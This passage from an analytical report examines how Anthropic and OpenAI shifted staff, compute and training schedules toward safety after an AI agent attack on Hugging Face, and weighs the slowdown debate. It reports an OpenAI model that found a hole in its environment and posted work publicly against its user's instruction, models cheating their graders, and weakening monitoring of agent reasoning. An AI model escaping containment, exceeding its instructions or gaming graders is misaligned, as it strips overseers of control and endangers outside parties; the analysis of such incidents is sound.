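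By 30 November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Mathur reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior technical leaders. A hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but probably a much larger share of those who can train frontier models.

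Such a transfer enlarges safety work and shrinks capability research. If a company had 300 safety researchers and 1,200 capability researchers, moving 100 people to safety would raise the number of safety researchers per 100 capability researchers from 25 to 36. Hiring 100 new safety researchers would raise it only to 33, and the new hires would need time to learn the company's systems.

Anthropic has plenty of work that needs the transferred staff's skills. It is building highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own. It is also changing its RL tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm would make models harder to monitor. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This figure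 could reflect a thorough search or weak defences, and it doesn't show how many were serious.

Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are often only a few months apart and generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all of its research had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

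Anthropic probably loses less from the delay than it would from a complete stop, because it can use the chips for customers or to train existing models further. It has also postponed the launch of some finished models because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but adds that Anthropic has kept releasing updates to its top models. One update, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November.

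Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research is likely to have a small effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they would do 14 days' work during the wait instead of 16.8, and could make up the difference in just over two days once they had the new model. At the same speedup, the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would take 10 to 15 days to make up. The wait would matter most when a new model sharply speeds up research.

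The wait does not apply to safety teams, so they have a better research tool than their capability colleagues for up to two weeks. Anthropic needs no extra chips to provide this.

### Pressure from employees

The break-ins prompted more than 1,000 technology employees to petition the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, B360 Nepal reports. The labs also signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. Signing it required little sacrifice from the labs, as did their other calls for rules that would also bind their rivals.

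Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. Within a month, David Robinson left OpenAI and criticised its attitude to risk. Both men gave up jobs at leading developers to express these views, though two departures cannot show how common such views are.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition for staff also spreads good practices. He says that he asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This gives a developer a self-interested reason to fund safety even if customers don't reward it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise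 Anthropic's practices to show that they would fit in, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

Employees can press for safety only if they feel secure enough to speak. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers central to its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said an internal review had found that they broke clear rules on confidential information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

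The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had also warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. In a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the three warned that OpenAI's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid.

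Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. A company may reasonably dismiss people who leak its secrets. But if the remaining staff don't know which conversations with an outside investigator are allowed, they may avoid useful ones, whatever the true reason for the dismissals. OpenAI lost three people who understood the July attack well in the same weeks that Chen reported giving safety more compute, which cannot replace their knowledge.

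### Doubts about a general slowdown

The Trump administration and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, oppose a slowdown. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta's direction with OpenAI's. But Zuckerberg has said that Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay is compatible with his opposition to a slowdown, since a company can fix its own model without believing that its rivals should wait.

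Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new defences. On this view, some capability research is safety work, and a long pause would weaken the defenders. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument is most convincing for a developer that can control its own models, which OpenAI had just failed to do.

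Other critics suspect commercial motives. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's first announcement of the attack a "masterclass in branding and marketing", quoted in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). In her view, talk of rogue models and their abilities drew attention away from what the company had done. The Hot Air opinion article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Anthropic wants regulation that would hold back its competitors and rely on auditors with close ties to the company.

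Anthropic's delay is partial evidence against the second charge, because the company accepted it before any law bound its rivals. But several of Anthropic's measures would make commercial sense even if nobody outside the company were at risk. Restricted clusters, for instance, protect model weights and trade secrets from competitors. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public 11 days before it announced the delay, and new shareholders might worry about a scandal like OpenAI's.

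Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage. A newly listed company's share price can move that far for other reasons, and Anthropic's value had fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion since its first day of trading.

### How the incidents changed the companies' costs

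Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had evidence that its models could escape isolated environments. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent an hour finding a hole in its environment. The model then posted its work on a public website, although its user had told it to post only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and a better monitor, and restored limited access. But OpenAI's monitoring still did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

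Months before the attack, employees also warned executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company was not monitoring models properly during training. The New York Times reported the warnings, according to Newsroom America. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company recognised it needed to move faster and had held back models that did not meet its standards.

Staff and compute moved to safety on a large scale only after the problem harmed another company and became public. The attack hurt OpenAI in ways the earlier warnings had not, including halted research and a damaged reputation, so the developer itself now bore part of what had been an externality. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the incidents.

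In the basic spending model, a developer that counts only its own losses would respond to a larger potential loss by spending more on safety methods it knows to be effective and still nothing on speculative ones. In the earlier worked example, doubling the company's loss from a disaster to $200 billion raises its best safety budget from $0.69 billion to $1.39 billion if safety spending is highly effective (k = 1), but leaves it at zero if k is 0.1.

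The reported changes mostly fit this prediction. Engineers can test within weeks whether a monitor catches an escape or a network blocks it. OpenAI also extended its alignment training to more stages of RL, rewarding honesty and discouraging models from cheating their graders, but this too addresses behaviour that models already show. Amodei's staff figures and Chen's compute figure combine several kinds of safety work, so it is unclear from them whether research on more distant dangers gained staff or compute.

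The attack may not have been the main cause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Its own rules also required a response to Astra's possible Critical capabilities. If those rules were the main cause, the written framework deserves more credit. OpenAI's account is plausible because the strictest controls applied to Astra, but the company stopped many research runs before it had the results on Astra's capabilities.

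OpenAI stopped training first despite having close rivals, which the simplest race models do not predict. Those models treat safety only as something that slows a developer down, but an agent that attacks another company can also halt a developer's research. Rivals still limited how far OpenAI would go. Chen said that the company would not let itself fall far behind the frontier and that its goal was to set a norm for the industry. OpenAI also complained that it did not know its rivals' standards, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden information makes a joint slowdown harder.

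### Which changes might last

Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause but argued that a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, not wait for a fixed period. Anthropic's pretraining delay partly matches her advice, because Amodei said he would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. The 14-day wait is a fixed period, though Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it.

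Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents all of Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The figures in the table come from the companies or their executives.

| Change | Expected duration | Evidence that it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Temporary, and over by mid-October | Another pause when safeguards fall short, even just before a profitable launch |
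| OpenAI's monitoring, at about 20% of the inference it watches | Continuing | The same or wider coverage of later models, and a steady detection rate in tests with planted misbehaviour |
| OpenAI's shift of 5–10% of its compute | No end date announced | Safety keeps the compute during the next large training run |
| Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff | No end date announced | Most of them still do safety work a year later |
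| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Until January, or longer | The start depends on meeting a stated safety standard |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A trial | The company keeps or extends it when a rival is ahead |

A fall in monitoring overhead, like a fall in the safety share, could mean either greater efficiency or less safety work. Test results would show which, and the outside assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI in November may be able to check those results. One assessor, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will have time to examine the new safeguards, but not to see whether they last through several product launches.

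Anthropic's transfers could also lose part of their effect even if no one returns to their old job. If the company hires replacements for the people who left its pretraining and RL teams, safety will keep its new staff, but capability research will be as large as before. Job postings for those teams over the following months would give outsiders an early sign of this.
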